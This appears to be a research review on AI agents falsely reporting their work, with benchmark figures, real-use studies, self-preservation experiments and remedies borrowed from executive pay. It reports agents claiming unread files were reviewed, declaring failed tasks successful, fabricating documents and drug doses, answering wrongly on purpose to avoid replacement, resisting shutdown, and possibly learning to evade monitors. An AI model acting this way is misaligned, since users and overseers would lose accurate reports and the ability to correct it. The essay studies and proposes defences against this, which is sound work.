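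Some models can act on a known end without special training, and this finding does carry over. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 took the number of remaining rounds from the prompt and changed their behaviour completely. So nobody can dismiss the possibility that an AI agent would report differently in its last message by claiming that language models don't notice when the end is near. It is much harder to predict whether a given model would do so, since even two successive versions of Claude Sonnet behaved differently.

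Cooperation in a last round does not guarantee an honest report either. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated as often in round ten as in round nine, but Claude Opus 5, a later model in the same line, falsely claimed to have read every file in the payments test.

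## How often AI agents misreport their own work

Smyth and colleagues published OverclaimBench, a set of tests, in September 2026. Its 1,140 runs include the payments review in which Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed to have read every file. In 774 of the runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unread. In 622 of those 774 (80.4%), it misled its user by claiming to have read everything or by not mentioning the unread files.

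OverclaimBench has five tasks. In each, the agent reviews a set of files in which the researchers have planted defects, and writes a short brief.

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Security review of a company's infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 |
| Release check on a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Check of a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
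| Plan for a software team's next few weeks | 519 | 3 |

Eight of the twelve models were commercial and ran in their developers' own software. The other four, which anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code.

Nothing prevented the agents from finishing. The tools worked, the files fitted in the models' context windows, and the prompts put no pressure on the agents to claim success. The prompts also asked them to explain how they had decided what to review, so an agent that skipped files had an obvious place to say so. Each run got one of four verdicts:

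| Verdict | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| It skipped some and said so (admission) | 152 | 13.3% |
| It skipped some and didn't mention it (omission) | 213 | 18.7% |
| It skipped some and claimed to have read them all (false completion claim) | 409 | 35.9% |

Models misled their users in different ways, as these examples show.

| Model | Runs with an unread file | False claims, as a share of those runs | Omissions, as a share of those runs |
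|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% |

Grok-4.6 had the lowest rate of false claims among the twelve models, but with omissions included, it misled its user in 76% of incomplete reviews, which puts it near the middle. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest combined rate and GPT-5.6-luna the highest.

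### What counted as reading a file

Every task used the lenient rule from the payments review, which counted a file as read if the agent had seen one line unique to that file. Among runs that passed this test for every file, 17.8% had seen less than half the lines. An agent that saw one such line of each file and wrote "I read every file in full" would have passed, so the true number of false claims is probably higher.

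The count also leaves out false claims about how carefully an agent checked something. In a separate test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a planted error. In some runs, the model approved the proof, restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change, and said it had checked the argument line by line.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified each incomplete review as an admission, an omission or a false claim. It was given a list of which files the agent had and hadn't opened, so it only had to judge what the agent claimed in its final message and any saved report. It could easily have confused an omission with a false claim, since a phrase like "reviewed the service" is ambiguous. That error would not change the 80.4%, but mistaking an admission for an omission would.

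These rates come from demanding tasks. Simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the researchers used larger sets and spread the evidence for the defects across files. They also mainly used Claude Opus to develop the tasks, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models.

### What the misleading reports hid

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had opened every file. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the evidence for them and 1.8% when they hadn't, so the false claim itself didn't cause the misses. The ratio may also partly reflect which tasks led to false claims, because some defects were harder to find.

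Agents that admitted skipping files missed even more defects (76.8%), but their users, unlike those who received a false claim, knew the review was incomplete and could ask for the rest.

Reviews that admitted no gap were only slightly more likely to be complete than reviews overall. If we assume that the agents that opened every file reported no gap, 988 reviews looked complete, but only 366 of them (37%) were. A user who read no reports could have assumed that 32% were complete.

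### Failed tasks that agents reported as successes

In OverclaimBench, an agent can skip files and still give good advice. Advani (2026) looked at runs in which the task itself had failed, in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. The main data were 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. A program compared the company's database at the end of each conversation with what it should have contained, and found 1,730 failures.

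In 45% of failed runs with airline customers and 47% of those with retail customers, the agent ended by saying it had done what the customer wanted. One agent told a customer it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contained no record of this. Most runs succeeded, so these false reports of success occurred in only about one in ten runs in each domain.

In the telecom domain, the share was 3%, or 15 of 442 failures. The simulated customers there could check whether the agent's fix had worked. The low share fits the earlier model of reporting, in which a false report isn't worthwhile for the agent if the principal is likely to check. But these customers could also tell the agent that the phone still didn't work, and the agent may have reported honestly only because it had this information before writing its closing message. The telecom tasks also differed in other ways,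 and Advani doesn't claim that the customers' ability to check caused the low rate.

Advani's software sorted the closing messages by their wording. It counted phrases such as "has been cancelled" as claims of success and phrases such as "I cannot" as admissions of failure. About a fifth of the failures did not fit clearly into either group. A person who checked 200 of the other labels agreed with 91.5% of them. The method may still count some true statements as false claims of success, because an agent can truthfully say it cancelled one booking in a run that failed because of another.

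A second set of data doesn't require interpreting language, because agents reported the result by writing either "success" or "fail" in a database. The tasks used simulated apps for activities such as shopping, payments and music. Advani counted 1,879 failed runs in which the agent wrote a verdict, and agents wrote "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%). This count leaves out two agent designs that wrote "success" every time they finished. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the higher figure doesn't show that app tasks produce more false reports than customer service tasks.

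Some of these agents probably didn't know they had failed. The share of failures reported as successes was highest on the easiest app tasks (88%) and lowest on the hardest (70%). On the easy tasks, agents that wrongly reported success took fewer steps on average than agents that admitted failure, which could mean they stopped without checking their work.

### Why other models believed the reports

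A company might ask another model to read each log and flag false claims of success. Advani tried this with five models and several sets of instructions, and no model did it well.

The measure was the chance that a judging model would rate a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best result on the customer-service runs was 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents never saw, didn't help.

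Advani's explanation is that the judges treated a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. When they compared two failed runs, they usually rated the one where the agent admitted failure as more likely to have failed. This is partly reasonable, since an admission is good evidence of failure, but the judges gave far too much weight to the agent's claim of success.

Confident language can't fully explain the judges' errors. Removing the closing message raised the best judge's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. In the app tasks, where the judges saw only a list of actions and no closing message, the best score was 0.54. Advani found that the judges took a long and complicated list as a sign of success. An agent could therefore look through an account many times without changing anything and still appear to have done the job.

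The logs did contain useful clues. A simple program trained to recognize words and phrases that tended to accompany false success scored about 0.83 on customer-service tasks it hadn't seen. Its score fell to about 0.7 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. The judging models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The judge in OverclaimBench had a much easier job because a program had already identified the unread files for it.

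### Tasks that nobody could complete

An agent may hide that it skipped work it could have done. Guo and colleagues tested what agents do when the work is impossible. They gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 200 tasks and blocked each task, for example by breaking a tool. The table shows how often the agents failed to report the problem, averaged across the models.

| Obstacle | Problem not reported |
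|---|---|
| The tool for reading a file was broken | 63% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | 76% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was in the same folder | 54% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading a document | 72% |
| The document didn't exist | 61% |

In the third row, the agents answered from the other file without saying so. When the document didn't exist, agents wrote a fake one and saved it for the user in 45% of runs. A file counted as fake only if nothing in it or in the agent's answer hinted that the agent had made it up.

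Some misreports are unlikely to be honest mistakes, judging by the agents' logs. One agent searched for a dose of the drug Xarelto, printed "Dose found: None", and then gave the user a specific dose.

The wording of the request greatly affected how often agents reported problems. Many of the tasks in the first two rows required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, the share of unreported problems fell, from 88% to 53% for GLM-4.5. Some of the original failures to report may therefore have come from following instructions, since an agent told to answer with a single letter can't also report that a file wouldn't open. Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problems also helped, but GLM-4.5 still hid the problem in 30% of runs.

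### Complaints in real use

Test results don't show how often false reports reach people doing ordinary work. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) describes a case that closely resembles OverclaimBench. A user gave Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. Claude Code reported that all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11. Stories like this confirm that the problem occurs outside tests, but they don't show how often.

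*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. A model found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. The most common complaint, at 38%, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction.

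The 22.6% is about 3,600 episodes, which would cover at most 18% of sessions even if each happened in a different one. But developers can object only to false reports they notice. If a developer believes the report, closes the session and finds the fault a month later, the log contains no complaint. This method is therefore likely to miss the false reports that cause damage after the agent has gone.

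Another analysis covered 8,600 sessions, some of them from SWE-chat, a public collection that Tang and colleagues also used. A model compared what each agent told its user with the evidence in the log, whether or not the user had complained. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. A false report counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. In one case, an agent asked a user sixteen questions through a broken tool, got only blank answers, and then recorded a list of decisions the user had never made.

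Agents with long-term memory also make false reports. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts and memory files and ran them continuously for two weeks. In several cases an agent said it had completed a task when it hadn't. For example, one reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible.

### What each percentage is a share of

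The studies measure different things, so a higher percentage in one doesn't mean that its agents were less honest.

| Finding | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading reviews (Smyth and colleagues) | Reviews with an unread file | 80% |
| The same reviews | All reviews | 55% |
| False success in customer service (Advani) | Failed runs | 36% |
| The same runs | All runs | 6% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting (Tang and colleagues) | Developers' complaints | 23% |
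| Severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |

The same agent could have very different misreporting percentages, depending on what is counted. Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs, fails at 100 and reports 50 of those failures as successes. Users notice ten of the false reports and complain about them, and make 30 other complaints. The agent has made false reports in 5% of its jobs and 50% of its failures, and false reports account for 25% of complaints.

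The choice of denominator can reverse a result. In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade agents to give parts of the work to subagents, which are other instances working under the main agent's direction. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Misleading reviews rose from 81% to 94% of incomplete reviews but fell from 46% to about 30% of all reviews. A user delegating a job would prefer the version with subagents, although its reports on incomplete work are more often misleading.

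An agent that delegates to subagents can also pass on their false reports. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which says the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

Comparing models across studies is just as risky. GPT-5.2 reported 13% of its failures as successes, the lowest rate in Advani's customer-service data. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested were misleading in 94% of their incomplete reviews. Failing to fix a booking and leaving a file unread are different kinds of failure, so these figures don't show that OpenAI's models became less honest.

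### Are the rates falling?

Some of the developers' own figures have fallen sharply, but independent tests don't yet confirm that agents' reports are becoming more reliable.

Claude Fable 5's rate of dishonest code summaries was 4.6%, down from 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied (2026), citing the report that Anthropic (2026) published with Fable 5. Yet Fable 5 misled its user in 40 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs. A model can evidently be much more honest in code summaries than in reports on a long review.

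OpenAI has had similarly mixed results. Its model o3 made false claims about its own actions, so OpenAI trained the successor, GPT-5, on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 always reported that a document didn't exist, but in 63% of cases it hid that its reading tool was broken. The later GPT-5.6 models rarely admitted that they hadn't read files. Training against one kind of false report doesn't seem to prevent the others.

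OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, on simulations of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flags cover every kind of serious misbehaviour, so their total could halve without any drop in false reports.

Astra also scored 0.0% on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems. According to the AI news site Transformer, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he did not find such sudden falls to almost zero encouraging. A model might have learned to avoid one behaviour without becoming more honest in general. METR, which evaluates AI models, had raised a related worry about GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on METR's software tests more than any earlier model. The Decoder reports that METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so obvious, and warned that a much better-behaved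 successor might have learned to evade detection.

Fewer flags can also mean weaker detection. METR (2026) found that AI companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could be fooled. OpenAI says Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Progress isn't uniform, even in developers' own tests. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, is less honest under pressure than its other recent models and more often follows instructions to state things it knows to be false.

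The trend in real sessions is also unclear. Tang and colleagues found that complaints overall became less frequent over time, while inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them, so complaints about it could have become more or less frequent. For example, if total complaints fell from 100 to 60 per hundred sessions and the share about inaccurate self-reporting rose from 20% to 30%, those complaints would have fallen from 20 to 18. If the share rose to 40%, they would have increased to 24.

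A better test would give the same long reviews to successive models and compare each report with the log. OverclaimBench could be used this way, but Smyth and colleagues' results don't include Astra or Mythos 5.1. Within the Claude and GPT families they tested, the more capable models were no more likely to report that a review was incomplete.

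## Whether the approaching end causes the misreporting

The studies that counted false reports didn't vary whether the agent would still be around afterwards, so their percentages can't show whether its absence had anything to do with the result. Take the agent that opened 175 of 221 files and wrote that it had read them all. At least four things could explain that claim:

- The agent reckoned that its session would be over before anyone found the gap.
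- Its training had rewarded reports that looked finished, so it wrote one.
- It had lost track of which files it had opened.
- It was running out of room or budget, and hurried.

Hurry and habit can overlap. An agent might skip files because it is hurrying and then, out of habit, claim to have read them. Hurry explains the skipping better than the claim, because an honest report such as "I ran out of room after 175 files" takes no longer to write than a false one.

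### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what should happen to false claims if a researcher changes one thing about the job.

| Explanation | Agent hears that someone will ask later | Its memory is kept | A check comes before the end | Someone asks if it finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckons on being gone | Fewer | Fewer, if someone could hold it to account | Fewer | Admits the gap only if it expects a check |
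| Trained to look finished | Same if it is a fixed habit, fewer if it writes for a grader | Same | Same if it is a fixed habit, fewer if it writes for a grader | Often admits the gap |
| Lost track | Fewer only if it looks back | Fewer if the notes list what it did | Fewer if it sees the result | Repeats the mistake unless it looks back |
| Hurries | Little change | Fewer if it can finish the work later | Little change | Admits the gap |

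Telling the agent that someone will ask later doesn't separate the explanations well. An agent that misreported because it expected to be absent should become more honest, but so should one that has learned to write for its grader. The late version of o3 became more honest when it believed its grader rewarded honesty.

Adding a check before the end does not isolate the cause much better. Anthropic advises developers to give its coding agent a test it can run, because the agent otherwise stops when the work looks done. But a failed test gives the agent new information as well as a reason to be careful, so the low rate of false success among agents whose telecom customers could test the fix is consistent with several rows of the table.

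Memory is more useful for testing whether the approaching end causes the misreporting, if it lasts beyond the report but doesn't help with the job itself. Then only an agent that considers what happens after its session should care whether its memory survives.

### Stopping early near the end of the context window

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) gives the most detailed account of agents that stop early and oversell the result. On large jobs with loose instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and reported that it had finished. This mostly happened near the end of its 200,000-token context window.

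In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something. Opus 4.5 wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, and described this as an "additive approach". When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it hadn't.

The timing suggests hurry, but that explanation fits the next model, Opus 4.6, less well. Its context window is a million tokens, and Greenblatt puts the start of the trouble at roughly 500,000 to 700,000, when plenty of room is left. The amount of work already done may matter more than the room remaining.

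The admission is hard to interpret. An agent that was counting on nobody finding out would have some reason to keep up the story, though not much if the person asking can read the code. It also seems unlikely that the agent had lost track, but a direct question may have prompted it to check again. Greenblatt is unsure how much the model knew about such gaps when it wrote its reports.

Opus 4.5 was less forthcoming with other AIs. When a reviewing agent pointed out missing work, Opus sometimes cited time constraints that didn't exist. If Greenblatt gave it a budget, it used the budget as an excuse to stop. When asked about the time constraints, it said it had been looking for an excuse to exit. Greenblatt doubts, though, that the model can observe its own motives much better than another AI reading the log could. He also had the software prevent Opus from stopping until it typed that it had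 completed a checklist, and it sometimes typed this when it wasn't true.

Greenblatt mainly blames the way graders scored hard-to-check work in training. Opus 4.5 tended to skip the harder parts of a job, which a program couldn't easily test. He guesses that training had rewarded it for leaving out parts where it might visibly fail, and for not mentioning the omissions. If training also penalised long runs, or failed those that overran the context window, it could have taught the model to hurry, which could explain the timing.

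A practitioner's observations can reveal behaviour that short tests miss, such as the invented time constraints, but they can't easily separate causes. A context window fills up only after a lot of work, when the awkward parts of the job may be all that remains, so Greenblatt couldn't tell whether the nearly full window or the awkward work caused the behaviour. He doesn't count how often it happened, and he says his use is unusual because he gives agents very hard tasks and often leaves them unsupervised. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 no longer wrapped up early near its context limit, but both could be right about different kinds of work.

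### Running out of room or time

Models react to their own estimates of how much context they have left. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers at the AI company Cognition saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was running out of space, even with ample room left. *The model that learned to worry* (fischerafael) reports that the model consistently underestimated its remaining tokens, and that Cognition's fix was to enable a million-token context window.

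The nickname for this is "context anxiety". Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, looked for it in six models solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks one at a time. The largest puzzles had 12 disks and took 4,095 moves. Although every puzzle fitted within the models' limits, in 73% of its failures Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave up because it predicted the solution would be too long. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure was 5%.

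When models expressed concern about running out of room, they overestimated the tokens required by about 24%. Otherwise they underestimated them by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues asked for these estimates only after the model had answered, so the estimates may partly be excuses. Although the models' reason for giving up was mistaken, they gave up openly and didn't claim to have solved the puzzle.

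The wording of a prompt can greatly change this behaviour. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026), models could choose when to replace earlier text with a summary. The model Kimi typically did so when its context was about 84% full if it had been told to consider it at 85%, and at 29% without that instruction.

Shortage of time doesn't seem to explain false claims well. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models series of programming jobs, with two to four hours per step and a timer the agent could read. Only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the limit. The agent reported the step as complete and named no gap in 52% of failed steps, and cited the time budget as a reason for stopping in only 3%. These results don't rule out every kind of hurry, because an agent with an hour left can still be short of context.

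The two Claude models named specific gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while no other model did so in more than 37%. Three of the other models ran in the same software as the Claude models, so the difference probably lies in the models themselves. That fits training as the cause better than it fits the approaching end.

### What the agent knew

Many of the agents Zeng and colleagues tested may have believed their reports. They typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. On a web-layout task, one agent passed every public test but sized some elements wrongly. Only 2 public tests covered that kind of element, compared with 22 hidden tests.

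*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can faithfully report a mistaken judgement. Yang and colleagues found 56 claims in which an agent had inferred that something worked from a single completed step or a limited check. In another case, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested 100.

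These agents never had the right information, but an agent can also lose track of information it once had, and this becomes more likely on a long job. Anthropic's *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the context grows. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) reports that task completion fell from 83% to 66% when the agent's history was compressed tenfold, but the study didn't test whether the agent's reports were honest.

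OverclaimBench provides the best evidence against losing track as a general explanation for misreporting. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. An agent with a few files left can easily miscount, but losing track is a much less plausible explanation when an agent has read so little. Such an agent isn't short of room either.

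Smyth and colleagues suggest that training causes the misreporting, but they didn't test this. They note that OpenAI blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Training is the best-supported of the four explanations, given OpenAI's account and the experiments in which small models learned to bluff from reward alone, but nobody has shown that training produced the false claims in OverclaimBench.

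An agent can also reason its way into a false statement. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), agents assigned work on behalf of employees, some of whom had a confidential reason for avoiding a colleague. Of the 135 agents built on open models that tried to respect that wish, 107 gave false or misleading reasons for it, though nobody had told them to deceive. Their written reasoning often acknowledged the evidence against a claim and then concluded that the claim wasn't false. Taraz and colleagues don't treat such reasoning as proof of intent, because it can differ from what drives the model's behavior. It does show why a false statement may not fit neatly into either "mistake" or "calculation".

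### Do agents act on their own continuation?

An agent can exploit its coming absence only if whether it will continue affects what it does. *SURVIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this more general point in 142 scenarios where a simulated person gave an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or report its own fault. The researchers counted it as self-preservation when the agent acted to block, postpone or undo a step that would shut down, replace, restrict or retrain it, whatever its motive.

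Across 15 models, this happened in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents cited their own fate in 37% of these cases, the task in 30% and other people in 19%.

The agent's stated reasons changed with the situation in a sensible way, though stated reasons can be misleading. It cited its own fate in 10% of episodes when it faced permanent deletion and in 3% when it faced a restricted mode instead. It cited the task in 12% of episodes in both conditions. In another comparison, agents deliberately answered questions wrongly in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score changed nothing.

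Some agents act to preserve themselves, at least when a scenario raises the issue. In 9% of the self-preservation cases, or about 165 episodes, the agent also misreported, claiming to have taken a step that it hadn't.

But these agents were trying to avoid being deleted, whereas a departing reporter takes advantage of being gone when the outcome arrives. A user who asks for a review of a payments service doesn't threaten to delete the agent.

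One part of the study, closer to the reporting question, varied whether the agent's actions would be recorded and reviewed. In the original scenarios, the agent learned that its session would not be kept and that nobody would see what it had done. In the altered versions, a regulator or outside reviewer would receive the full log. This lowered the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the intended outcome by 4 percentage points, but the change was not statistically significant (the 95% interval runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 1). Zhang and colleagues changed the record and the reviewer together, and they measured self-preservation rather than the accuracy of work reports. The result does not support the idea that agents take advantage of leaving no trace, but it is only weak evidence against it.

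### Experiments that come close

No published experiment seems to have varied only whether an agent persists and then measured whether its work report was true, though several have varied related conditions.

Zhang and colleagues cite one experiment in which telling agents that they would be permanently terminated had no clear effect on how often they took a rule-breaking shortcut. In another, telling one model that the user would read its spreadsheet later raised covert misbehaviour by up to 25 percentage points under one prompt. The second result suggests that the prospect of a later reader doesn't always make an agent behave better.

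*Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes an agent that prepares company financial reports while its survival is under threat. The researchers checked whether it falsified the reports and then asked it about the falsification. The prompt also told the agent that hardly anyone would monitor its work, so a false report could be a response to the threat, the lack of monitoring or both.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures honesty by having models report which factors influenced an answer, under different rules for auditing those reports. Models left out more of the real factors when auditing depended on what they reported than when it didn't. The researchers treat this as evidence only of the effect's direction. It suggests that models can adjust a report to suit an audit, but the study didn't vary the models' own persistence.

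In Multi-step SWE, an agent's mistakes remain in the code for the next step, and most tasks ask it to keep a handoff note. Agents still often reported failed steps as complete. But without a matching set of jobs that ended after one step, we can't tell whether the later steps made their reports more honest.

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a strict token limit and varied what the prompt said about it. Agents fixed 53.5% of the programs when the prompt didn't mention the limit, 57.9% when it did, and 60.7% when it had an unrelated sentence of the same length instead. The small gain from mentioning the limit may therefore not have come from knowing the budget. The most useful lesson for a future experiment is that a sentence about memory could also change a report by accident, although this study measured repairs rather than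 honesty.

### An experiment that would isolate persistence

A researcher could let an agent work on the payments review until it has opened most but not all of the files, then save the run, make four copies and ask each for its final report. All four copies would have the same work done, the same files left and the same room remaining.

Before writing, each copy would learn whether its memory of the job will be erased or kept for its next session with the same company, and whether an engineer will compare the report with the log a week later or nobody will. Both statements should be true, and the four versions should be equally long. A fifth copy could receive an unrelated sentence, as in the budget experiment.

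In the earlier model of when a false report benefits the agent, the later loss is *sL*, where *s* is the chance that the agent is still present and *L* is what it then loses. Erasing the agent's memory brings *s* close to zero, and removing the check brings *L* close to zero. An agent that misreports because it expects to be gone should therefore become more honest only when its memory is kept and a check is coming. The false-claim rates in this table are invented to show the patterns.

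| Condition | Reckons on being gone | Writes for any expected checker | Fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory erased, no later check | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Memory erased, later check | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Memory kept, no later check | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Memory kept, later check | 30% | 30% | 60% |

A copy that lost track of its work would look much like one with a fixed habit of misreporting here, so the researcher should afterwards ask every copy whether it opened all the files. If a copy still answers wrongly with the log in front of it, an honest mistake becomes more plausible. Testing for the effect of hurry requires a separate comparison between copies with the same unfinished work but different amounts of room left.

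The researcher should also ask some extra copies what will happen to their memory, because the behavior of an agent that ignored or disbelieved the statement can't show whether persistence matters to it. Every copy needs enough room to write its report, because a missing claim about success is neither honest nor false. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, nearly all the attempts that ended without such a claim had hit a limit.

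In the second column, the later check lowers false claims by 30 points when memory is kept and has no effect when it is erased. With 100 independent runs in each condition, the margin of error on the difference between these two effects is about 19 points, so the experiment would probably detect a difference of 30 points but could easily miss one of 10. Detecting the smaller difference reliably would take about 750 runs per condition.

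An agent that cares about its model's reputation rather than its own session would be harder to identify. It would become more honest whenever it expected a check, even with its memory erased, so it would look just like an agent that writes for any checker.

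## Ways to keep a report honest when its author will be gone

A principal can make false reports less worthwhile without first finding out why agents make them. In the earlier reporting model, whether a false report is worthwhile depends on a few terms, and each of these remedies works mainly by changing one of them.

| Remedy | What it changes in the model |
|---|---|
| Check before the agent leaves | The chance of being caught (*q*) |
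| Pay later, or take pay back | When the reward (*B*) arrives, and whether the agent keeps it |
| Reward honest admissions separately | What the agent gets for admitting a gap (*h*) |
| Make someone who stays answer for the report | Whether the later loss (*sL*) reaches anyone |

An instance of an AI agent about to end may not respond to a penalty clause in a contract, but a penalty the grader applies during training can still make later instances more honest.

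### Checking before the agent leaves

With the model's original numbers, checking 40% of reports deters even an agent who is certain to be gone, if a check always finds the gap. If a check finds only half of the gaps, the principal has to check 80% of reports. If it finds only 30%, even checking every report isn't enough.

What the reviewer checks therefore matters as much as how often they check. A program can compare the claim "I have read all 221 modules" with the log, and the agent's wording doesn't affect the result. The same is true when customers can test a fix themselves, as in the telecom tasks.

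A reviewer who relies on the report is easier to mislead. The judging models in Advani's study gave too much weight to a confident closing message, and people can make a similar mistake. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people shopped for products with help from one of two chatbots. Training had rewarded one chatbot for customers' satisfaction at the end of the conversation, and the other for their satisfaction once they knew how the purchase had turned out. Participants first rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71.

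These participants were shoppers who couldn't inspect the goods, so an auditor with access to the log should do better. But the result is a reason not to ask a principal or a grader to score a report on how satisfactory it sounds.

Test results are harder for an agent to influence, unless it writes the tests. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write tests for a program and then write the program. The model learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass them. A principal can avoid this by having someone else write the tests or by hiding some of them until the agent has finished.

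If checking everything takes too much work, a random sample will usually catch large gaps. Suppose an auditor picks ten of the 221 files in the payments service at random and checks whether the agent opened them. If the agent left 46 files unread, the sample has about a 91% chance of including at least one. If it left only one unread, the chance is under 5%, and that file could still contain the error that produces the wrong balances.

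### Deferred pay

A company could pay a retiring executive's last bonus only after the results she forecast have come in. In *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism*, Marinovic and Varas explain why a company would limit this delay. In their model, an executive can raise measured performance either by working harder or by manipulating the figures, which harms the company later.

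To stop all manipulation, the company would have to tie much of her wealth to its results after she retires. She would then have no more effort to give, but she would still bear the risk of events she can't control, and the company would have to compensate her for that risk. Suppose a deferred bonus has an equal chance of becoming $1 million or $3 million. If she would accept a guaranteed $1.7 million instead, the company spends an average of $2 million on a bonus worth $1.7 million to her. In the model, the company does better to tolerate some manipulation and to defer pay mostly while she is still in the job.

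But deferring pay within her time in office moves part of the problem to a later year. If some of her pay depends on results in year eight, she has less reason to inflate the year-seven figures when doing so would lower the next year's results, but more reason to inflate the year-eight figures. Long-term incentives also shrink as her departure approaches, so they restrain her less. Pay that depends on results after she retires is expensive, but she can't inflate those results because she no longer controls the accounts.

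### Clawbacks

A clawback lets a company pay a bonus on time and take it back later. A US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires listed companies to recover incentive pay that executives received because of results the companies later corrected. The rule covers the previous three years and doesn't require proof of misconduct. It also applies to former executives, so retiring no longer protects them from this kind of loss.

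Companies have rarely used clawbacks. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) counts 235 companies that disclosed corrections to past accounts in 2025 and eight cases in which companies invoked a clawback, up from two the year before. Many of the corrections may not have affected anyone's bonus, so these numbers don't prove weak enforcement. But clawbacks deter little if they are rare. In the reporting model, with a reward of 10 and one report in five checked beforehand, a clawback of the whole reward deters a departing agent only if it follows at least 37.5% of the false reports that the checks miss.

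The rule also applies only to corrected accounts, which makes it better suited to claims about the past than to forecasts. A forecast that proves too optimistic needs no correction, so the rule does little about the final-year forecasts that Cassell and colleagues studied.

Even so, the threat of clawbacks seems to have led companies to check their accounts more. University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025) describes a working paper that used data from 2019 to 2024 to compare newly affected companies with ones that already had clawbacks. The first group hired more accountants and paid higher audit fees. The researchers had expected boards to protect executives by raising their pay or linking it less to performance, but found neither. They can't yet say how much misreporting has fallen, because accounting errors often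 take years to come to light.

Earlier evidence shows that executives can respond to clawbacks by managing earnings in other ways. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015) matched 236 companies that had adopted clawbacks by choice with 236 similar companies that hadn't. After adoption, executives relied less on discretionary accounting estimates that can inflate earnings, but more of them cut spending on things like research to reach their targets. Total earnings management rose slightly. Companies that relied more on such cuts had higher profits and share returns for a time, but the advantage was gone after three years.

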